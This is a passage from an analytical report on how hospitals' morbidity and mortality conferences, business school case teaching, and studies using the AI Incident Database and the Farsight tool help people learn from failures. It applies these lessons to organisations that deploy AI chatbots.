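De Vos and colleagues recommend a skilled moderator who protects an open atmosphere and invites comments from people who may find it hard to speak up. They also advise discussing the process of care instead of debating in hindsight whether the outcome was preventable. This matters because anaesthetists judge the same care more harshly when they know it ended badly. They concede that how to create a blame-free meeting is not well understood. A strong team spirit can help or hinder discussion, since colleagues who support one another may also hold back criticism.

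### Errors that conferences do not discuss

Hospitals can hold a conference every week and still discuss few errors. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained observers to conferences at four American academic hospitals in 2000 and 2001. The observers recorded 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery.

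| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Time spent on invited speakers | 43% | 0% |
| Time spent on audience discussion | 15% | 37% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Such errors that the group attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

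Pierluissi estimated that a typical participant would hear seven discussions of errors a year in internal medicine and 44 in surgery. According to UCSF, the researchers suspected that much of the difference arose because surgical training programmes had to present all deaths and complications every week, while internal medicine had no such requirement. Without it, the meetings seem to have become more like lectures. Even in surgery, leaders seldom said plainly that the group was discussing an error or admitted to one of their own. These figures are 25 years old, and another UCSF physician argued in 2003 that many conferences had already improved.

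Surgeons also leave out many complications despite the rule. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) compared a year of conference reports from a general surgery division with a registry. For the registry, a trained nurse reviewed 1,439 operations, about a quarter of the total, using standard definitions. The nurse found complications in 28.9% of them, while the conference reported a rate of 6.4%. The death rate was 1.9% in the registry and 0.9% in the conference reports.

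The Hospitalist reports that the nurse found 28 deaths in the sample, of which the conferences had noted only 14. Of the other 14, six were due to the patient's disease, and seven happened after the patient had moved to a medical ward or gone home, where the surgeons were no longer looking. The record of the remaining death was incomplete. A deployer could easily miss failures in the same way, because a customer who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer usually finds out it was wrong after the conversation is over.

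David Flum, a surgeon who commented on the study, said that the conferences were "never really intended to be a surveillance system" and that not every death has a lesson in it. Some of the patients had cancer or dead bowel that surgeons discovered only during the operation. A conference that misses half of the deaths may therefore miss fewer than half of the lessons. But people who hear about complications only at the conference will have a poor idea of how common they are, which matters when they judge which risks deserve a check.

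Errors that do no harm are even less likely to come up. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, gives the example of a surgeon who fails to provide treatment to prevent blood clots after an operation. The conference will not discuss the error until a patient has a clot, by which time the surgeon may have made it many times. Only nine of the 766 cases in the French study were near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. *National survey of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences* (2006), a survey of 34 American institutions, found that 74% of surgical departments discussed all deaths but only 50% discussed all complications.

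Pang and colleagues suggest that a group reluctant to start a conference begin with near misses, so hospitals do not have to wait until a patient is harmed. In one of their examples, a dog received ten times the intended dose of a sedative. A student had miscalculated the dose, and staff had skipped the technician's usual check to save time. They noticed the error within three minutes, gave an antidote and watched the dog for six hours. The staff involved reviewed the error among themselves the same day, but Pang and colleagues advise recording such events in case they form a pattern.

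### What participants think and what hospitals change

Doctors generally like the conferences. Lecoanet and colleagues surveyed participants in 54 conferences at three French teaching hospitals in 2012, and 698 of 1,134 replied. Of these, 91% were satisfied with how their conference was run, but only 34% fully agreed that it was conducted satisfactorily. Sixty-three percent fully agreed that it improved patient safety, including 68% of senior doctors and 53% of trainees.

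Among participants whose conference analysed failures thoroughly, 72% fully agreed that it improved safety, compared with 42% of those whose conference did not examine failures. After adjustment for other features of the conferences, the odds of full agreement were 2.31 times as high according to the paper's abstract, or 2.46 times according to its detailed results. These figures measure opinions, and staff in a department that takes safety seriously may both analyse failures well and think highly of their meetings. Of the five things a course might improve, a survey like this falls under awareness.

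There is a little evidence on learning. Pang and colleagues describe research in which participants answered more multiple-choice questions correctly at the end of conferences that used SBAR. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but people who have just heard a clear presentation should remember more of it, whether or not they could apply it to a different patient a month later. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, evaluated a standard presentation template at an American academic hospital by scoring presentations on eight aspects of quality, which also measures the meeting rather than what participants can do afterwards.

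The evidence that hospitals change something after a conference is stronger. François and colleagues followed their 59 conferences for a year and identified 282 improvement initiatives from 42 of them. Most concerned staff or organisation, and 72 created or amended checklists, protocols or policies. The hospitals carried out 76% of the initiatives at least in part. They evaluated the effect of only 26%, and used a formal indicator or audit for only 12%, so nobody knows whether most of the changes helped.

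To compare what the conferences achieved, the researchers scored each one by adding up points for its initiatives. Each initiative could earn up to six points: one for naming a person in charge, one for a deadline, two for completion and two for evaluation. Among the higher-scoring half of conferences, 81% presented cases in a standard format with visual aids, compared with 29% of the others. Recording decisions was also associated with a high score, and both associations held after statistical adjustment.

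The study's method may partly explain the result for recording decisions. The researchers found many of the initiatives by reading conference documents, so a group that wrote down its decisions would score higher than one that did just as much but kept no record. This bias is less likely to explain the result for standard presentations, although well-organised departments probably do many things well at once. Churchill and colleagues report a similar result from a before-and-after comparison, in which a Canadian hospital made 45 policy changes after adopting a structured format called the Ottawa M&M Model, and none before.

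### Effects on patients

Few studies have measured whether patients do better after morbidity and mortality conferences are introduced. Elmenshawy, Fayed and colleagues (2016) report one of the larger attempts in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, a collection of conference abstracts. They introduced structured, blame-free morbidity and mortality conferences in two 15-bed intensive care units in Alexandria, Egypt, and recorded the outcomes of 4,589 patients between January 2012 and December 2015. The groups held 18 conferences, discussed 36 deaths and made 96 recommendations. The last 14 months were a washout period to see what happened after the programme ended.

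| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths discussed | 28 | 8 |
| Recommendations carried out | 80% | 60% |
| Mortality before the conferences | 44.2% | 21.0% |
| Mortality after their introduction | 25.1% | 20.5% |
| Mortality in the washout period | 28.3% | 25.2% |

At first sight, more effort seems to have brought more success. The unit that discussed more deaths and carried out more recommendations had a large fall in mortality, most of which lasted. Mortality in the other unit hardly changed, then rose above its starting level.

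However, the study had no comparison unit without conferences, and Elmenshawy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for confounding factors. If the first unit began admitting less severely ill patients in 2013, its mortality would have fallen without any conferences. Its starting rate was also more than twice as high as the other unit's, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. A drop of 19 percentage points after discussion of 28 deaths is so large that explanations like these seem likely to account for at least part of it. The researchers also compared complications in spring 2013 with those in December. Three of the 11 comparisons they report showed a statistically significant fall, including one in pneumonia among patients on ventilators.

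Other single-hospital studies have conflicting results. Pang and colleagues, who favour the conferences, cite reductions in mortality of up to 40% and a halving of malpractice claims. François and colleagues cite some studies that found fewer cases of pneumonia or cardiac arrest and others that found no improvement in patients' outcomes. Hospitals also have more reason to publish if their results improved after they started a conference.

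Such comparisons can prove little, as a recent example shows. *Optimizing patient outcome in intracranial tumor surgery* (2024) reports that 0.8% of a neurosurgery department's patients died, and attributes this partly to the department's practice of documenting and reviewing adverse events. Published rates elsewhere range from 1.1% to 16%. But the study lists only five deaths, so two or three more would have brought the department into the published range. The department's patients may also have been healthier than those in the other studies.

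De Vos and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there is "no definitive evidence" that M&M conferences achieve their educational or safety aims, and later work does not seem to have changed this. They explain that evidence is hard to obtain partly because complication rates depend on many things besides the conferences, and researchers cannot separate the conferences' effect from that of other advances in care. There is also no agreed measure of a conference's success. Conferences range from an occasional talk about an interesting case to a systematic review of local data, so a result for one may be of little use in judging another.

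Rare outcomes make the effect of these conferences even harder to measure. Suppose a complication affects 1% of patients and a conference would reduce it to 0.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level, a trial would need about 22,000 patients in each group. In practice it would need even more, because it would have to assign whole departments to hold conferences or not, and patients in the same department tend to have similar outcomes. The lack of proof therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect. But hospitals have held these conferences for a century without finding out how much they help, and a deployer that copied the practice could easily do the same.

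### Heart surgeons and their colleagues' failures

The study of heart surgeons mentioned earlier, *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013), covers 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The operation was a new form of coronary bypass that surgeons perform without stopping the heart. About 3% of the patients died in hospital.

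For each operation, KC and colleagues counted how many of the surgeon's earlier patients had survived the same procedure and how many had died. They made the same counts for the surgeon's colleagues at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the patient's risk of dying, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the time period, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

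Each of a surgeon's own earlier successes was associated with about 0.7% lower odds of death, while each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds. On average, surgeons did not seem to learn from their own failures. Each death among colleagues' patients was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, and colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

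The evidence that surgeons learn from colleagues' failures is weak, which limits its support for failure review. The estimated effect is significant only at the 10% level, so zero is within the usual margin of error. In a further analysis, the apparent benefit of colleagues' failures grew with the number of patients the surgeon had lost, and surgeons who had lost none showed no detectable benefit. KC and colleagues also cannot rule out that patients' risk or hospitals' safety changed over time in ways their data do not show.

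It is also unclear how the surgeons would have learned. KC and colleagues did not measure attendance at M&M conferences and could not observe what surgeons knew about one another's cases. The surgeons could plausibly have learned through a weekly conference, a conversation in the corridor, or a new rule that the hospital introduced after a death.

Deaths at other hospitals had no detectable effect. KC and colleagues included them to check whether an industry-wide change explained their results. This is perhaps the study's most discouraging result for a course on failure cases, because most of the failures in such a course happen at other organisations. The surgeons may not have heard about those deaths, so the result does not show that a well-written account would have taught them nothing. It does suggest that a failure elsewhere has little effect unless somebody passes it on.

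In a later study of heart surgeons, *Giving up learning from failures*, Lee and Park (2024) conclude that a surgeon's own repeated failures can both help and harm their learning.

### What deployers can borrow

Doctors have advantages that deployers lack. Human anatomy does not change, so a lesson about blood clots can stay useful for a whole career, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. Surgeons at a conference also have years of training and have often performed the operation under discussion, so they can fill in what the presenter leaves out and object when an explanation makes no sense. Managers who hear that a chatbot retrieved the wrong document may have no way to tell whether that is true.

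The law also protects the conferences. UCSF explains that lawyers cannot use them to support malpractice claims, so doctors can admit errors with less risk. A deployer should not assume it has similar protection. If a company's review concluded that its chatbot had misled customers, the minutes might help a customer who sued. Companies can sometimes keep a review confidential by involving lawyers, but that makes the lesson harder to share with other staff, let alone other organisations. Without legal protection, people may stay silent about their own mistakes because of risks that a skilled moderator cannot remove.

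In other ways, deployers are better placed than hospitals. The veterinarians could not repeat the mare's recovery with a second anaesthetist to see whether her oxygen would still fall, so their chain of whys remained plausible but untested. A deployer that has kept its logs and still has access to the same version of the model can ask a chatbot the same question fifty times, change one document or instruction, and see whether the error disappears. It can also have someone check a random sample of conversations against fixed definitions, as the nurse did with operations. This would show how many errors its reviews miss, with much less work than reading thousands of medical records.

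The procedural parts of the M&M conference seem easiest to adopt: a rule about which cases the group must discuss, a standard format for presenting them, a named person responsible for each action, and a check at the next meeting. The evidence links some of these to more changes being made, and none of them requires medical training. They would probably help a deployer fix its existing systems more than foresee problems in new ones.

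In one recent variant, clinicians do practise foresight. In 2016, the surgical department at Leiden University Medical Center, where de Vos and colleagues work, replaced its conference on single complications with weekly meetings of each surgical team. The surgeons, trainees and ward nurses review every patient discharged in the previous week, including those who did well. They also go through every patient scheduled for the next week to anticipate problems, so they discuss each case once before the outcome and once after it.

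De Vos and colleagues think that this gives staff a better sense of how often things go wrong and reinforces precautions that worked, but they report impressions rather than measurements. The format would make measurement fairly easy. A team could write down which of next week's patients it expects to have complications, count its hits and false alarms a few weeks later, and see whether its d′ improves over the year. A deployer could do the same with the new uses of AI it approves, although it would have far fewer cases and wait longer for the results.

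## The business school case method

In a business school class, unlike in the weekly surgical meetings at Leiden, nearly all the discussion happens before the participants learn the outcome. Students read about a manager who has to make a decision, commit to a choice and defend it. They sometimes leave without learning what the manager did.

### How a case class works

A case usually has 10 to 20 pages of text and another 5 to 10 of figures, according to Harvard Business School professor David Garvin's *Making the Case* (Harvard Magazine, 2003). Each case describes a real organisation up to the point where someone has to make a decision. Most cases put the student in that person's position, often with some relevant information deliberately left out.

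Students first prepare alone. *Learning by the Case Method* (Hammond, 2002), a Harvard note for students, allows about two hours for each case. Students skim the case, read it again closely, list the problems the manager faces, analyse the figures and settle on a recommendation. They should talk to a study group only after that, because students who leave the thinking to the group miss the practice they came for.

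The instructor often opens the discussion with a cold call, picking a student without warning to recommend a course of action and explain it for five to ten minutes. The instructor then puts the same question to the other 80 or so students. Up to half of the grade depends on class participation, so few students can avoid taking a position. Instructors mostly ask questions and only occasionally give their own views. Sometimes they reveal at the end what happened, but Hammond warns students that "the outcome isn't the answer either." Students should treat it as one more option to compare with their own.

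Students in a case class have to reach a decision without knowing whether the situation will turn out well or badly, as a deployer does when approving or rejecting a new agent. In an M&M conference, the participants already know that something went wrong and work backwards to the reasons.

A teacher could write a case about the Air Canada chatbot as it might have stood a week before launch. Participants would read the airline's bereavement page and a description of the chatbot, then each would write down which questions the chatbot should be allowed to answer and what to test first. They would hear about Jake Moffatt's tickets only after writing down their answers.

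### From law school to business school

The method began in legal education. When Christopher Columbus Langdell became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, American law students mostly memorised textbooks and recited them in class. Langdell had them read the decisions of appeal courts instead and work out the legal principles for themselves under close questioning. Many students were outraged, and enrolment fell from 165 to 117 in three years. But by 1920 the case method was the dominant way of teaching law in the United States.

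Wallace Donham, a graduate of the law school, became the second dean of Harvard Business School in 1919. He persuaded a marketing professor to publish a collection of business problems instead of a planned textbook, and funded a team to write more. Donham also changed the kind of case students read. A court's decision includes the ruling and the reasons for it, whereas a business case, he wrote, "contains no statement of the decision reached by the businessman". He also wanted cases to include irrelevant facts, so that students could practise picking out the relevant ones.

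More than 80% of Harvard Business School's classes used the case method in 2015, compared with about 30% of class time at other top schools, according to Poets&Quants' *How They Teach The Case Method At Harvard Business School* (2015). Quartz's *The problem with Harvard Business School case studies* reports that students there complete about 500 cases before they graduate.

Harvard Medical School adopted a variant in 1985 that may suit AI better. A group of six to eight students reads a patient's story in five or six short segments. After each segment, the students list what they need to know to understand it and look that up before reading the next. For an AI system, the segments could be the proposal, the test results, the first week's logs and the first complaint. Participants would practise deciding what to find out, as deployers must whenever they plan a test.

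### Does deciding on paper build judgment?

Defenders of the method believe students develop judgment by making hundreds of decisions with incomplete information, hearing how others reason about the same facts, and building a stock of situations to draw on later.

The case method could make students much better at defending decisions without making them better at deciding. Students get a lot of practice, but practice builds reliable intuition only if it comes with good feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argued, and a case class gives feedback mainly on how well a student argues. The class may never learn what happened. If it does, it learns only the result of the option the company chose, and cannot tell whether the others would have done better.

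The practice may also encourage people to act too readily. Garvin, who generally admires the method, concedes that it "does little to cultivate caution". Classes reward decisiveness, and students can become "trigger-happy" even though the wisest choice is sometimes to wait. Visits from the managers in the cases may reinforce this. Poets&Quants describes a class about Cynthia Carroll, a mining executive who had to decide whether to shut the world's largest platinum mine to stop deaths there. When she visited, she answered "Never, not once" to students who repeatedly asked whether she had ever doubted her choices.

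If a course rewards deployers for boldly approving AI projects, they may set a higher threshold for flagging a use, and so flag fewer of the uses that will fail as well as fewer of the sound ones. Teachers could reduce this risk by accepting "run this test first" as a full answer if the participant says which result would change the decision.

Hearing other people's reasoning should help when classmates know different things. Hammond points out that participants from different jobs test the lessons each has drawn from experience. However, Garvin observes that during a discussion few students change their minds and positions tend to harden. Participants may also lack relevant experience. Armistead, in *How Useful Are Case Studies?*, lists among the method's disadvantages that it encourages "the blind to lead the blind". Among managers new to AI, one confident person who misunderstands how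 a chatbot retrieves documents could mislead everyone else. Asking participants for written predictions before and after the discussion would show whether it had made them more accurate.

The idea of building up precedents comes from law, and it fits business less well. *Reconsidering the case study method in management education* (Orpen, 1982) says that Donham hoped business cases would form a body of precedent like the one courts produce. But Donham also wrote that in business "practices and precedents have no weight of authority". The *Marketing Science* editorial *Save Research—Abandon the Case Method of Teaching* makes the same objection, and adds that business cases lack rigorous adjudication and that case teaching often ignores research findings. Nobody settles whether a company's strategy was right in the way a court settles what the law requires. An AI failure could be a better precedent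 than a strategy if engineers have established its cause by experiment.

Even a sound precedent is useful only if it comes to mind. In one experiment, "all that glitters is not gold" reminded people of "every cloud has a silver lining", which also mentions a precious metal, but seldom of "don't judge a book by its cover", which means much the same. The psychologist Brian Ross trained students on probability problems and then tested them on new ones. If they had learned a principle from a problem about the weather, 73% applied it to another weather problem but only 43% to a problem about golf. Students had the same difficulty with the fortress story and the tumour, and some of the best experiments on case teaching test a way to reduce it.

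### Comparing two cases

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), taught people to use contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on a future event. For example, a city and a firm building a power plant disagreed about the price of electricity because their oil price forecasts differed. They solved the problem by tying the electricity price to the actual oil price.

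The 270 participants were business students and middle-level sales managers on real training courses. In pairs, they had about 20 minutes to read and discuss two cases of about 225 words each. One was about a merchant and a buyer negotiating over a shipment, and the other was about two brothers who had inherited a farm. Both disputes ended in a contingent contract. Some pairs described each solution separately and judged how successful it was. The others answered nearly the same questions about both cases together, and also had to identify the key parallels.

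Participants then negotiated a new dispute that did not resemble either case on the surface but in which a contingent contract would be useful. Some negotiated as a team with their existing partner, while others negotiated alone. Loewenstein and colleagues counted how many negotiations produced a contingent contract and compared the results with those of negotiations between people who had received no training.

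| | Compared the cases | Studied them separately | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated as a team | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 42 of 171 (25%) |
| Negotiated alone | 17 of 41 (41%) | 3 of 18 (17%) | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Total | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 37 (22%) | 50 of 213 (23%) |
| Earlier studies, individuals | 47 of 81 (58%) | 20 of 83 (24%) | not given |

People who studied the cases separately did no better than people who had studied nothing. Those who compared them used the lesson almost twice as often (40% against 22%), and their contracts in the simulation had an average expected value of $4.76 million, against $4.28 million after separate study. The groups were small, though. The difference in how often people used the lesson has a p-value of 0.06, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 37 percentage points.

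The earlier studies make the effect more convincing. Their combined gap is 34 points, with a plausible range of about 20 to 48. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as students who were given the same cases separately. The combined figure also includes an experiment from 2000 and a 2003 study led by Gentner. All of this work comes from the same three researchers.

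In the earlier studies, each negotiation had two trained people in it, and either could propose the contract. Suppose that one person's idea was always enough and that people thought of it independently. The probability p that any one person thought of it then follows from

1 − (1 − p)² = share of negotiations with a contingent contract

For 58%, p is about 0.35, and for 24% it is about 0.13. On this estimate, a manager working alone would miss the lesson about two times in three, even after comparing the cases.

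Comparison seems to work because it makes people notice the principle. Loewenstein and colleagues had raters read a sample of the written answers from 2003. The principle appeared at least partly in 55% of the answers from pairs who compared the cases and in 32% of those from pairs who considered the cases separately. Only 18% of the pairs who considered them separately mentioned the first case when discussing the second, although they had read both within minutes.

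The 2000 experiment is the closest to an ordinary case class. In *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life*, Thompson, Loewenstein and Gentner asked some management students to advise the main character in each of two cases, and asked others to derive a principle by comparing the cases. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a face-to-face negotiation as those who gave advice. Among the students who gave advice, its quality did not predict what they did later. This is a reason to doubt that good discussion shows a case course is working, because people can give sensible advice about someone else's problem and still not recognise the same problem when it is their own.

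None of these experiments tested a full case class, with two hours of preparation and a long debate. In the 2003 experiment, participants negotiated straight after the training, so it does not show how long the lesson lasts. A contingent contract was also always a good idea in the test, so someone who had learned to propose one in every negotiation would have scored perfectly. The test therefore measured whether participants proposed one when it was useful, but not whether they would also propose one when it wasn't.

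*Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training* supports part of the result. In its first experiment, people who compared examples applied negotiation strategies better than people who rested, and so did people who had a different kind of brief training with varied examples. In that second kind of training, examples set in the same context worked as well as examples set in different ones, so a course might not need cases from widely different industries.

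Deployers could adopt comparison with almost no extra work. A group that has read about the Air Canada chatbot could read a second case in which staff and software worked from different versions of a rule, then write down what the two cases have in common. The group could then compare the chatbot with one that answered refund questions without trouble, although the negotiation experiments did not test comparing a failure with a success.

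### Case teaching compared with lectures

There is much less evidence on whether students learn more from cases than from other teaching. Osigweh (1989), in *Casing the Case Approach in Management Development*, reviewed the method and found few well-designed studies of its merits. Later work has not obviously filled the gap. Jennings (1996), in *Strategic management and the case method*, surveyed lecturers in the United Kingdom, who thought cases succeeded in getting students to participate and in developing communication skills but were less successful at developing strategic analysis. The survey collected teachers' opinions about their own classes and did not measure what students learned. *Overcoming the Problem With Solving Business Problems* (2018) argues for reforming the method but does not compare it with lectures.

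When Harvard Medical School introduced a case-based curriculum, it chose the first students at random and compared them with classmates who were taught traditionally. The two groups had similar scores on board certification tests and did not differ significantly in biomedical knowledge. Students from the new curriculum reported feeling more competent with patients' psychosocial problems and more comfortable with people. Studies at other medical schools found somewhat lower scores on basic science examinations, equal or better performance on clinical ones, and high satisfaction.

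In medicine, students who learn from cases seem to gain as much knowledge as other students, or nearly as much, and may gain better practical skills. Their confidence is harder to interpret because they rated themselves. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned managers to cases or lectures and then checked the quality of their decisions at work a year later, which is the result a deployer would most want.

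### Critics of the method

Chris Argyris, an organisational theorist at Harvard, watched instructors teach executives by the case method and published his criticisms in 1980. He argued that the instructors claimed to want open discussion but kept control of it. In his view, participants learned to solve problems without questioning the values and policies that had caused them, and so applied little of what they learned in their own organisations.

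Instructors prepare the discussion in detail. Harvard's teaching notes describe how the debate is likely to go, and most include a plan for what to write on each blackboard. Poets&Quants describes a "no right answer" principle, but also a professor who tells the class never to start a price war without a credible low-cost position. According to Harvard's teaching guide, some intervention is justified because students' comments can be incorrect, confusing or irrelevant.

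That defence is stronger for AI failures than for business strategy, because questions such as whether a chatbot read an outdated page have a right answer, and an instructor who knows it should correct the class. Steering is more harmful when the instructor only has a favourite theory. Leading questions may bring participants to the wrong cause, and they may believe it more strongly because they seemed to find it themselves. An organiser could guard against this by collecting everyone's written explanation before the instructor speaks.

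Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, objects that cases give people confidence without experience. *Jack's Turn* (Mintzberg, 2014) describes a student who refuses to recommend a strategy for a huge company he had barely heard of the day before. The student next to him makes a clever point or two, graduates, and goes on to run companies the same way. In an interview with the McGill Reporter, Mintzberg called people "whose confidence exceeds their competence" dangerous and said business degrees attract and encourage them.

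Mintzberg's evidence is weaker than his argument. In *MBAs as CEOs* (2017), he describes how he and Joseph Lampel followed up 19 Harvard graduates whom a 1990 book had listed as outstanding successes. By his account, ten clearly failed as chief executives and another four had questionable records. But people listed at the height of their success often do worse afterwards, and the study had no comparison group. Mintzberg accepts that the results "did not prove anything".

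Mintzberg also cites a larger study by Danny Miller and Xiaowei Xu, which had a comparison group. It covered 444 American chief executives who had appeared on magazine covers between 1970 and 2008. Companies performed worse after the cover stories whether or not the chief executive had a business degree, but those led by executives with the degree declined faster, and the gap was still significant seven years later. The comparison deals with the problem of picking people at their peak. However, it provides little evidence about the case method, because most business schools use cases for only part of their teaching, and people who choose to take the degree may have been different to begin with.

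Orpen replies to critics of the method that managers have to act on complicated situations they only partly understand, and that cases are better practice for this than lectures. He adds that most modern courses teach concepts as well as cases. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that cases are useless, but Orpen offers no data, and realistic practice can still leave people overconfident. Mintzberg prefers courses in which practising managers reflect on their own experience. A deployer could combine the two approaches by having participants study a published case and then look for the same weakness in a system they run.

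Other critics object to the point of view the cases take. In *Restating the case*, Bridgman, Cummings and McLaughlin (2016) argue that the usual history of the method, a smooth development from Langdell to the present, leaves out the disputes. According to Quartz, they found that Donham came to doubt his own creation during the Great Depression. By the early 1930s he wanted leaders who thought about broad social problems, not just particular companies. In 1921 he had hired a union leader to teach and defended the appointment against local industrialists. Bridgman admits that Donham's later statements may have been partly public relations. Harvard Business School did not dispute the findings and replied that the debate about the method continues there.

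The viewpoint a case takes affects whether it improves judgment, whatever Donham thought in 1932. If the Air Canada case followed only the manager in charge of the website, participants might spend the hour on costs and launch dates and never consider how a grieving customer would act on a confident answer from the chatbot. Bridgman suggests that teachers use cases to examine how managers think, as well as to teach students to think like them. In a failure review, participants could ask why a sensible manager would not have thought to check the chatbot.

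### Consent and the shape of the story

Companies can influence which cases get written. A case writer usually needs a company's help to learn how it made a decision, so the company may be able to refuse or ask for changes. It has little reason to approve an account that makes it look careless, especially while a customer might still sue. It will presumably prefer an account of a failure it has fixed, or one that ends with a manager taking charge. Writers commonly disguise cases to some degree, according to Archway Publishing's *The Classic Case Method*, but doing so may mean changing details that matter, such as the industry or what the system did.

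A case based on public records, such as the tribunal's ruling on Air Canada's chatbot, doesn't need the company's consent. The ruling is more embarrassing than anything the airline would probably have approved, but it contains almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. Teachers can only use AI incidents that someone has reported, and even then they may often have to choose between a candid case with little technical detail and a detailed one that the company has edited. Inside a single organisation they can avoid this choice, because staff can write up their own incidents for colleagues only.

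Armistead also lists as a disadvantage that a case study "is not realistic and may be misleading". A case has to make sense as a story, so somebody has already decided which 15 pages of facts belong together. Even a case with a few irrelevant figures therefore spares the reader much of the work of noticing that there is a problem. A deployer's first warning is more likely to be one odd answer among thousands of ordinary ones.

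The usual format also needs a manager who faces a decision, and many AI failures may not have one. Perhaps nobody at Air Canada decided that the chatbot should explain refund rules in its own words. One team may have looked after the policy pages and another the chatbot, each assuming that the other kept the two consistent. A standard case would have to invent a manager who faced that choice, and participants would then practise a decision that nobody at the airline had known they were making. A more faithful version would give participants the two teams' job descriptions and the launch plan, and let them discover that no one was responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

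## Experiments in which people study AI failures

In the negotiation experiments, researchers counted how often people who had studied cases applied the lesson to a new problem. Few researchers have tried anything similar with AI failures. The four closest studies each measured a different outcome: students' opinions, the number of harms people could list, how accurately people worked with a model, and how well they predicted its errors.

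### A class with the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, many of them from the press, about times when an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute class at Carnegie Mellon University that used the database. The class opened a graduate elective on the ethics of machine learning. At the time, the database covered just over 400 incidents.

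Each student read summaries of ten incidents from a different page of the database, so that they would not all look at the latest ones. The student then chose one incident and answered six short questions about it: who had reported it, what field it happened in, what the concern was, who was responsible, who could have been harmed, and what anyone had done about it. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The class ended with a discussion of the database's limitations.

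This was a kind of structured review, but students did not have to say why the system had failed or what somebody could have checked beforehand, which are the questions a deployer most needs to practise.

The students filled in one questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it, and 30 of them completed both. Two thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and the others reported no change. The questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning. Safety rose from 9 students to 12 and accountability from 3 to 6, while fairness fell from 9 to 6 and transparency from 6 to 3. These shifts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 on one test and 0.34 on another).

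If the shift was real, it may simply reflect the contents of the database. The researchers classified 16 of the 31 incidents that students picked out as being about safety. A collection dominated by discriminatory hiring software might have moved the same students towards fairness. Prior knowledge may have mattered too. Five of the 10 students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability after the class, compared with one of the 20 without it.

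The study had no control group. Two of the three researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn against generalising from one small class.

This study measured awareness, which was its stated aim, but none of the other four things a course might improve. Nobody asked the students to predict which systems would fail. Most still believed afterwards that machine learning experts had a crucial role in preventing harm, but the database had not given them a better idea of what those experts should do. Awareness can also change without changing behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced people's general trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning.

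### Listing harms with Farsight

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, which are plain-language instructions to a language model. It works inside the program where they write the prompts. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (*FARSIGHT*, 2024) designed it after interviewing ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

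When someone writes a prompt, Farsight shows news articles from the AI Incident Database whose text resembles the prompt. It also uses a language model to generate possible uses of the application and harms that could result. In the full version, users can explore and edit a tree that branches from uses to the people affected and then to the harms. Farsight Lite leaves out the tree.

The researchers tested the tool on 42 other Google employees. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then worked on a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide. The guide combined a Microsoft procedure for thinking about harms with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

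The 14 people who had used Farsight listed on average 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and the 14 who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people, since three of them accounted for the drop. The increases after both versions of Farsight are too large to attribute to chance, and people no longer had the tool when they did the last exercise.

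It is less clear that the extra harms were worth listing. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool the participant had used. Average ratings did not change significantly after any of the tools. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 out of 4 for likelihood. With ratings this noisy, the average likelihood or severity of the harms could have changed somewhat without being detected.

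The main problem is that nobody launched the summariser and recorded what happened, so there is no way to count false alarms or missed failures. Better raters would not have solved this. Some of the harms participants listed, such as students using the summariser to cheat, could also happen even if it worked perfectly. Deployers should care about these harms too, but a person can get better at listing them without getting better at foreseeing when a summary will be wrong.

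The study also can't show whether past failures helped, because participants saw the incident articles together with harms that the language model had generated, and no group saw only one or the other. Participants rated the panel of articles lower than the tool's other features. Some did not want to stop and read, and some found the articles irrelevant. While they worked on the toxicity detector, for example, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some participants quickly saw that a toxicity detector might have the same bias, while others passed over the report, like the students who read the fortress story but didn't use it.

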